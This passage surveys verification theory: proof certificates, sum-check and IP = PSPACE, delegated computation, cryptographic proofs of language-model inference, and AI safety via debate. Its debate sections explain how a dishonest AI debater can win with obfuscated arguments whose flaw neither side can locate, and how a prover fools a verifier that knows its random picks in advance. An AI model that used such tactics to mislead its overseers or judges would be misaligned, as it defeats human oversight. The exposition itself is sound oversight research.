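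A certificate can also be enormous. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². A computer can check that division in a second. The paper also proves that none of the 2^7825 ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 7,825 works.

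They wrote the problem as a logical formula with a variable for each number, true if the number belongs to the first part. For each triple, the formula requires that the three variables are not all true and not all false. Removing triples that could never cause a conflict left 3,745 variables. A program split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the values of 12 to 49 variables, and a solver showed that every case was impossible.

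The proof is a long list of further conditions that the solver derived. To check most of them, the checker assumes the new condition is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the list already contains "A or B" and "A or not B". If A were false, B would have to be both true and false, so the checker can add "A". The list ends with a contradiction, which proves that the original conditions can't all hold.

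The checker also has to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility. The statement that none of the cases applies is a formula, and a solver can produce a proof that it is never true. A separate proof covers the simplifications, including the decision to put 2,520 in the first part, which is allowed because the two parts are interchangeable.

The full proof was almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor hours, so a verifier who starts from the published file saves less than a fifth of that time.

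*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the proof, using a formally verified checker. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor days, and converting it into a more detailed 389-terabyte version took another 871. The check itself took 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof, but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The certificate increased confidence in the result but did not save work. A reader no longer has to trust the solver, but still has to trust that the formula expresses the original problem. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with a 19-line program, which is short enough to check by hand.

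The size of this proof doesn't show that every proof of the result must be long. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists. The NP and coNP limit concerns whole families of problems, so it doesn't determine how short a proof of any single fact can be.

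## Interactive proofs with a stronger party

Suppose the contractor knows that a network has no round trip that visits every site exactly once. He may have no short certificate to prove it, but he can still convince the manager if she can ask him randomly chosen questions and accepts a small probability of error.

The test for non-isomorphic networks already worked this way, because the checker picked one of the two networks at random and disguised it before asking the program about it. In the mid-1980s, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave a general definition of such tests, and Babai independently proposed a similar one. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe a polynomial-time verifier and a prover with unlimited computing power that receive the same claim. They exchange messages, and the verifier, which may make random choices, then accepts or rejects the claim. An interactive proof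 must have two properties.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover, however powerful or dishonest, gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3.

The values 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary. If the verifier repeats the conversation 500 times and takes the majority result, its chance of error is less than one in a trillion.

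The verifier needs both randomness and conversation. If it made no random choices, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole exchange as an ordinary certificate. If the verifier makes random choices but receives only one message, most theorists suspect that it can check little more than NP. A fixed number of rounds is probably not enough either. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) point out in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that if it were enough for every problem in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels above a certain point would be the same. Few complexity theorists expect such a collapse.

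### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0s and 1s to its variables. With 60 variables, the sum has 2^60 terms, but the protocol takes only 60 rounds and the verifier evaluates the polynomial once.

Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10.

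1. The prover claims a total of 10 and sends 4x + 3, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for x and confirms that 3 + 7 = 10. It then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, for which the prover's line gives 23.
3. The prover sends 5 + 13y, which is g(5, y).
4. The verifier confirms that 5 + 18 = 23 and picks a random y, say 7, for which this line gives 96.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96 itself, and accepts.

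Now suppose the prover claims a total of 11. If it sends the correct line, 4x + 3, the verifier finds that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 and rejects. The prover therefore has to send a different line, such as 5x + 3, whose values add up to 11. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover has to defend the value 28, when the correct value is 23. It can send 5 + 18y, which passes the next check because 5 + 23 = 28, but this line agrees with the correct one only at y = 0. If the verifier picks y = 7, the prover's line gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the correct value, 96, and rejects.

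A dishonest prover succeeds only if a random pick is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. So if the summed polynomial has m variables, with degree at most d in each, and the verifier picks from a field F (here the numbers 0 to 100), the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most md/|F|. In the example this bound is 2/101, or about 2%, and a larger prime makes it as small as the verifier likes. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that an honest prover always succeeds and that a bound of this form holds for dishonest ones.

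The bound depends on the order of the messages. A prover that knew the verifier would pick x = 5 could send 60x + 26. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 (26 and 86) add up to 11, and its value at 5 is 23, which is correct. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the false total.

The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Some polynomial of degree 100 equals 4x + 3 at every number from 1 to 100 but gives 4 instead of 3 at zero. It supports the false total of 11, and the verifier would detect the error only by picking x = 0.

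### From counting failures to PSPACE

To apply the protocol to a task, the verifier rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial. For values of 0 and 1, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The last polynomial sums to 3 over the four combinations of x and y, which is the number of assignments that make "x or y" true. Sum-check can therefore prove how many assignments make a formula true, even when that number is zero.

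A method check can take this form. Suppose a formula with 60 variables is true for each run on which the agent fails, and no variable appears in it more than 200 times. The prover claims the formula's total over all runs is zero. The verifier works modulo 2^61 − 1, a prime larger than the number of runs, so no nonzero total can equal zero modulo that prime. The prover sends 60 polynomials, about 92 kilobytes in all, and a false claim passes with probability at most 60 × 200 / (2^61 − 1), or about one in 190 trillion.

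This holds even if the agent fails on only one of the 2^60 runs, which a verifier who sampled runs would almost certainly miss. A single failure makes the total 1 instead of 0, so the prover has to send a wrong polynomial, which differs from the correct one at almost every point. But the prover's first message has to account for every run. If the prover simply adds up the values, computing that message alone takes at least as long as an exhaustive check.

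This result surprised theorists, who, according to Lund and colleagues, had generally believed that interactive proofs could verify little more than NP and that coNP-complete problems had none. Their protocol verifies a claimed count of the ways to pair N workers with N jobs when each worker is qualified for only some of them. This count is the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s that records who is qualified for what. The verifier asks for N smaller counts, one for each job the first worker might take, and checks that the counts for jobs that worker is qualified for add up to the claimed total. It now has N claims to check, so it merges them two at a time. To merge the claims about tables C and D, it asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. It checks that the polynomial matches the two claims at x = 0 and x = 1, then picks a random x and takes the polynomial's value there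 as the merged claim. If either original claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too.

Every question in this protocol is about the permanent of another table, so a program that is supposed to compute permanents can serve as the prover. This gives a checker of the kind Blum and Kannan defined, and the user doesn't need a separate, more powerful prover.

According to the lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, the Lund result dates from 13 December 1989, and Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE on 26 December. Shamir's protocol handles formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", much as turns alternate in a game between an agent and its environment. It replaces "there exists" with a sum and "for all" with a product, so the formula is true exactly when the result is not zero. In a "for all" round, the verifier checks the product of the two values instead of their sum.

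Each product can double the polynomial's degree, and the polynomial would soon be too long for the prover to send. But 0 and 1 are their own squares, so replacing x² or x³ with x doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. The protocol keeps the degree low by adding rounds that make this replacement one variable at a time.

Every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can calculate the best chance any prover has of persuading the verifier by working through the tree of all possible conversations, reusing its memory as it goes. The class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is equal to PSPACE.

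Deciding whether any agent can succeed at a task is PSPACE-complete when runs have polynomial length, so a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer, whether yes or no. If the answer is yes, the verifier can ask the prover for one action at a time, each with a proof that the agent can still succeed whatever the environment does next. This way, the verifier doesn't need a full description of the successful agent, which could be too long to read.

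The prover may need exponential time for this. According to MIT, when a computation uses S bits of memory, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps. For 60 bits, that is more than 10^100 steps. The computation itself takes far fewer, because a machine with 60 bits of memory has only 2^60 states and must stop or repeat itself within that many steps.

### Provers that run in polynomial time

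A server that runs a computation for a customer can't be expected to spend exponentially longer proving that the result is correct. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol in which an honest prover also runs in polynomial time. One of its examples is a volunteer search for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^n − 1. A volunteer who reports that a range of numbers contains none could be wrong or lying, and the organisers don't want to repeat the search.

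The protocol treats the computation as a circuit made of layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. It represents each layer by a polynomial that passes through the values of all its gates. If a layer has two gates with the values 3 and 10, the polynomial is 3 + 7t, which gives 3 at t = 0 and 10 at t = 1. A wrong value for either gate produces a different line, which matches the correct one at no more than one point. The protocol then works from the output down to the input.

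1. The prover states the output, which the verifier turns into a claim about one point on the top layer's polynomial.
2. The value at that point is a weighted sum over the layer's gates. A sum-check on this expression leaves the verifier with claims about two points on the polynomial of the layer below.
3. The prover and the verifier merge the two claims into one, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about two tables.
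4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the input. The verifier knows the input, so it evaluates that polynomial itself.

This prover handles the computation one layer at a time, whereas earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one large algebraic expression. Its running time is polynomial in the number of gates. The verifier's running time is the length of the input multiplied by a factor polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of gates. Soundness doesn't depend on how much computing power a dishonest prover has.

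The verifier saves time only if the circuit has few layers, so most of the computation must be able to run in parallel. If each step has to wait for the previous one, the circuit has about as many layers as steps. An exhaustive check suits the protocol because it can test every state separately. For the network, a circuit could test all 36,051 failure sets in parallel and then add up the failures in 16 further layers. The manager's work would depend mainly on the number of layers and the length of the plan. Her work would still be manageable for a check of all 2^60 states, but the contractor would have to run all 2^60 tests.

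The verifier also needs a short rule describing which gates feed into which, because reading the whole circuit would take as long as running it. When a circuit has no such rule, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier study it before the input arrives. This preparation takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit, and the verifier can use the results in only one conversation.

### Short proofs without a conversation

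A succinct non-interactive proof is a single short message that anyone can check quickly. Much of the method comes from Kilian's 1992 protocol, which still required a conversation between prover and verifier. The prover writes a long proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random positions, and sends a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. The prover can't change the proof afterwards unless it finds another text with the same fingerprint, which should be infeasible. Micali removed the conversation by using a hash of the prover's own message to select the positions. This weakens the guarantee, because a prover with enough computing power could break the hash function, and a weaker one can keep trying privately until it gets positions that pass the check. If the example modulo 101 worked this way, a dishonest prover would need only about a hundred tries, so real systems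 use far larger numbers. Micali's security proof also treats the hash function as truly random, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that later work made it highly questionable whether any actual function can replace a random one.

Researchers now apply such proofs to neural networks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's output came from a particular set of weights. On Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

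The overhead compared with an ordinary run depends on the length of the input. The model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 2,000 tokens take about 2.8 × 10^13 operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. If the test input was about that long, the proof took at least several hundred times as long as the run.

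The same paper proposes a much faster scheme. The prover takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of a run, and the verifier checks the proof in 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. The scheme reveals the values of the neurons on a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation, so its speed isn't directly comparable to zkLLM's.

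Splitting a language model into layers can also shorten the wait for a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer, with hashes that tie each layer's output to the next layer's input. For models up to 768 units wide, the proofs take up about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, or about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers. With enough processors, the total time is that of an ordinary run plus the time to prove the slowest layer, though the total amount of work stays the same.

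*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the approach to training. Its certificates took 41 to 59 seconds to produce, took less than half a second to check, and were about 17 to 20 mebibytes long. They cover the outcome of training, whereas two of the earlier systems in the paper's comparison require a proof of each training step. The tests used the dimensions of published models but synthetic numbers as inputs, so they measured the method's running time and certificate size without certifying the training of an actual model.

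### Sealed boxes and wrong programs

All these protocols need a precise description of the computation. In sum-check, the verifier ends by calculating g(5, 7) from the formula. A verifier that has only a sealed box with switches and a lamp can't do this, because a switch can be set to 0 or 1 but not to 5. Some polynomial matches the box's results at every setting, but computing its value at (5, 7) generally requires all of those results. The verifier could ask the prover for the value but couldn't check the answer.

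No other protocol can avoid this in general. Suppose a prover who knows everything about a 60-switch box claims that the lamp is green at every setting. If exactly one setting is red, a dishonest prover can give the same answers that an honest one would give about an all-green box. The verifier can detect the lie only by trying that setting itself, so the earlier bound for randomised checkers still applies.

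An oracle is a black box that a machine can query. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1992) shows that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. The proof uses a question equivalent to asking whether a box has an odd number of red settings. A machine with little memory can answer it by going through all the settings and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. But a verifier that tries a million of the 2^60 settings has, on average, about a one-in-a-trillion chance of trying any given setting. Changing the colour of a setting it rarely tries gives a second box with the opposite answer. If the prover responds as it did for the first box, the verifier will accept almost as often as before, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two boxes.

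Researchers already knew of one oracle for which coNP problems have no interactive proofs, and many took such results as a sign that a question was beyond current methods. Lund and colleagues write that, as far as they know, theirs was the first theorem to contradict a published oracle result. This was possible because their proof rewrites a formula as a polynomial, which uses the formula's internal structure, and an oracle hides that structure. Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that IP = PSPACE also fails when the oracle is a human judge.

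Even when the description is complete, the proof covers only what the description contains. The contractor can prove that a program found no disconnection among the 36,051 failure sets in the wiring plan. If the plan leaves out a cable, or the program counts two parallel links as one, the proof is still valid. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol proves only that the prover executed the delegated computation correctly, so the customer has to establish separately that it was the right computation to delegate.

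The same applies to proofs of neural-network inference. In *NanoZK*, the verifier compares a commitment to the weights with the one announced for the model, which can expose a company that charges for a large model but secretly runs a cheaper one. The proof is equally valid if the announced model's answer is wrong.

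## Debate when the standard is a judgement

Some task specifications depend on a judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. Suppose the contractor earns a bonus if fewer than 10,000 of the 1,048,576 customer messages from last year were justified complaints about the network. The manager can read any message and decide whether it is a justified complaint, but she can't state a rule that would decide for her. To a verifier, her judgement is a black box that accepts one message at a time, and she doesn't have time to read them all.

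A single prover can't in general convince a verifier about a black box, but two opposing provers sometimes can. If a prover lies about one red setting of the sealed box with 60 switches, an opponent who knows that setting can name it, and the verifier then needs one try instead of more than 10^17.

### One path through the argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate questions that people can't answer or check unaided. The debate is a zero-sum game between two agents, which each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

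"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. The first agent recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly if the debate had stopped earlier, so it continues until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the verdict. The debate follows only one line of argument, so the agents never discuss beaches or weather.

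Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. The same method works for the customer messages.

1. The contractor claims that there were 9,000 justified complaints, with 4,000 in the first half of the messages and 5,000 in the second.
2. The manager confirms that the two counts add up. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and a critic names it.
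3. The contractor splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. They repeat this until one message is left.
4. The manager reads that message and decides who was right about it.

Each split halves the number of messages, so 20 splits reduce 1,048,576 messages to one. The argument is a binary tree with about a million leaves, but the manager inspects only one leaf and checks 20 additions.

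The critic's job is much harder, because it has to predict the manager's verdict on every message to be sure of naming a wrong half every time. If it ever names a half whose count is right, the contractor can answer truthfully from then on and win. If only one half is wrong at each split and the critic picks that half 95% of the time, it wins only about 36% of the debates it should win.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. The first agent wins if there is a statement it can make such that, for every reply, there is a further statement it can make, and so on, until the judge says yes. The same alternation between "there is" and "for every" makes the design of agents PSPACE-complete. Debate reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy with a fixed number of statements, and PSPACE with polynomially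 many. Optimal play can require far more than polynomial time. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

Unlike IP = PSPACE, the result for debate still holds when the computation consults a black box. Researchers who want to use human judgement as that black box therefore turned to debate.

With debaters this powerful, the judge can also skip nearly all the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation written as a circuit with 2^20 gates. One debater lists the value of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that 20-bit number, the gate's value and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. They prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only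 a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters can't play optimally in games that take exponential time to analyse. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. If the work under dispute takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T. When judgements are consistent, the number the judge must make doesn't grow with T.

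Their simplest protocol resembles the count of messages. One debater states what the computation's memory contained halfway through. The other chooses the half it disputes, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

A second protocol uses cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. For a language model, this only requires running the model again without the earlier messages. A debater that lies has to give consistent answers across copies without access to each other's questions. One debater writes out every step, the other disputes one of them, and the judge checks only that step.

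When the debaters also have to find the solution, the first debater proposes one and argues for it in steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest this for tasks such as drafting a law, where one misplaced comma can do serious damage but nobody has time to check every passage in every training example.

The guarantee applies only if a person could in principle have checked the whole argument. The judge can decide the debate by checking one step because there is a complete record of the work, a person could judge each step in it, and correct steps lead to the right answer. A system that has learned from millions of examples to recognise a good design may be unable to break its reasons into such steps, and then the debaters have no record to dispute. The record must also be short enough for the honest debater to write out, which rules out the exponentially large arguments that the PSPACE theorem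 covers.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

The 2018 proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong although neither can find the mistake.

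Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the judge will almost certainly end up with a range that contains no factor, and will confirm the dishonest debater's claim.

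Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might learn to distrust this trick. But they also ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. They describe a general method for defending an answer that may be false.

1. Choose a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
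2. Make sure that the sub-claim would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater then almost certainly relies on some false claims but doesn't know which, so the opponent can't find them by studying the debater's behaviour.

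The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments in which every step matters, since honest arguments often have the same structure. In two honest physics arguments, less than half of the argument tree contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at any endpoint was between about 100% and 96% confidence. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, and each is 96% likely to be right, the conclusion is 29% likely to be right. At 99% per step, this rises to 74%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed at least 99% confidence in an endpoint to favour the honest side, and considered this requirement unreasonable.

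Researchers studying debate concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore have few steps, or its conclusion must hold unless many of them are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

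1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true. A random draw turns this probability into yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover divides the current claim into sub-claims, and states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives joint probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be false together.
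4. A random draw from these probabilities assigns yes or no to each sub-claim. An agreed rule turns those answers into an answer to the current claim. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover selects a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with larger rewards.
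6. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose a claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, and exactly one of them is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each sub-claim as equally likely to be the false one, giving each a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. The prover could object that 90% is too low for one of the sub-claims. If the judge then rules on that sub-claim, the prover gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false. The prover's average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage.

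A dishonest estimator could use the same method against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true sub-claims. The estimator says that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. This makes the main claim look certainly false, yet each probability is off by only one percentage point, so the prover can win very little by disputing any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim has at most probability ε of having the wrong answer, however the errors coincide. For the argument with 100 necessary sub-claims, ρ is 100. If a conclusion depends on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn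 the majority.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator is caught in an inconsistency. If the argument is stable and has d levels, a prover that can answer every sub-claim can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If a prover always gives wrong answers, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol rejects unstable arguments instead of accepting false ones. As a result, it may reject a correct mathematical proof in which every step is necessary.

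The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. The result also holds only on average over questions, so the estimator may fail on a particular one.

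Even the estimator that the proof guarantees could be huge. With ten sub-claims per step, five levels and ρ = 4, the reward that separates honesty from constant error is 1/4,096. To make the estimator's error smaller than that, the theorem's formula allows a circuit with more than 10^18 gates, each of which may call the prover. That figure leaves out an unspecified constant and the length of the question. A much smaller estimator may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

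An earlier preprint also defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A version from July 2026 corrects the definition and the proof.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. The protocol makes Barnes and Christiano's idea of random checking precise.

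Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the first debater lists only 50, a single error would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. In that case, the opponent can win by pointing out that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

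For other rules, the opponent gives each sub-claim a weight. Every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the opponent makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability number ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. The opponent picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so it finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

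The debate then continues on the chosen sub-claim. After d levels, the judge decides one small question and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this probability is at least one in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. A full tree with 99 sub-claims at each of five levels would have about 9.5 billion endpoints.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, apart from the small chance that a false claim survives every repetition. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy. But the first debater still has to know the correct answers to its own sub-claims and find a stable way to divide the question.

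Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgements only by asking for them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, assuming that all the endpoints are different questions. If an argument splits in two at each of 20 levels, and both halves are necessary every time, then ρ is 2 and the judge may have to inspect about 2^20, or 1,048,576, endpoints, which is as many as the tree contains. The original saving of a million to one depended entirely on an opponent who knew where the flaw was.

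### Training and testing debaters

The theorems describe how good debaters would play, but debaters also have to learn to play that way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that start without knowing how the judge decides. In each round they receive a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the judge's verdict, but never learn the true answer. In some cases, cooperating debaters can learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposing debaters can't learn to at all. A cooperating debater raises the objections that best help both sides learn how the judge decides, while one that only wants to win may choose arguments from which neither side learns anything.

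Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince a judge, a simple image classifier, by choosing which few pixels of a handwritten digit it could see. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them, so the judge never had to decide whether a piece of evidence was genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless without this kind of reliable evidence, for example when two agents argue about a coin toss and nobody ever reveals the coin.

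Barnes and Christiano's human debates had no such restriction. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used ambiguous words whose meaning they changed later. Structured claims and cross-examination countered these tactics, but neither solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

According to Li and colleagues, three later studies, from 2023 and 2024, used language models and provide some evidence that debate helps certain limited model judges check other models' answers more accurately. They also cite a 2025 training method for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Better accuracy on standard questions is encouraging, but measuring it doesn't test the case that worries Barnes and Christiano, where a capable debater deliberately hides a flaw that its opponent can't find.

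### Judges who make mistakes

All these protocols treat the judge's answers as the truth. The debate about customer messages finds how many complaints the manager would judge justified if she read every message. If she tends to dismiss complaints written in clumsy English, the count will be too low, and an honest critic who predicts her verdicts perfectly won't correct it. This error changes the count only by the number of messages she misjudges. But if the claim were that no complaint was justified, one wrong verdict could reverse the result.

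Inconsistent judgement is easier to handle than bias. In the 2023 protocol, a debater can state that a person would call a particular study flawed with probability 3/4. If the opponent disputes this, the judge collects many opinions and compares the share that call the study flawed with 3/4. The protocol works when the final answer isn't too sensitive to these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If K is 1, changing every probability by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most about one point.

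The number of opinions needed grows with K² but not with the length of the work. It can still be impractically large. The constants in the published protocol require about 20 million opinions on the disputed question when K is 1, though a machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants. More opinions also don't help if most people share the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is consistently wrong on some questions.

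Another reply is to make the conclusion depend less on any single judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. They suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This helps with occasional errors, but not with a bias that all the voters share or that affects more than a fraction ε of the questions.

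They also show that one prover is enough for robust computations. They object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the number of judgements the judge makes is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the result can survive. For an error rate of 1%, that is on the order of a hundred judgements. This protocol is secure only against a dishonest prover with limited computing power, while slower protocols work against any prover.

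A judge's errors during training can do more damage than its errors in a single debate. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, any debater can be forced to make mistakes in proportion to d times k. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a supposedly correct label after each answer, the number of mistakes in a long run can stay close to the number of wrong labels. A debater sees only whether its argument succeeded, so one wrong verdict can mislead it about many later questions.

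## Whether checking is easier than doing

The network manager hires a contractor because she expects checking his layout to take less effort than designing one herself. Researchers who want to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves rely on the same expectation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike states as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a whole code base written by a language model. People would miss many of the bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it.

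For problems in NP, the claim that checking is easier than doing depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, and for some other tasks the claim is provably false. Much of the work that people want to delegate falls into neither group.

### NP problems and Wei's law

Solutions to NP problems are quick to check by definition, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds them for every such problem. Anyone who can check solutions can also find them by testing candidates one by one, so, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, the gap between the two tasks is the computation the search requires. A password of 60 random bits takes one test to check, but guessing it takes 18 years on average at a billion tests a second.

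Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, extends the idea to everyday work. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

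Preparation can make checking easier. A marker with an answer key can grade a competition problem immediately, and a good set of tests does the same for many programming exercises. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, but can then reuse them for any number of submissions.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

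- everyone agrees on what a good solution is,
- checking a solution takes a few seconds,
- a verifier can check many solutions at once,
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

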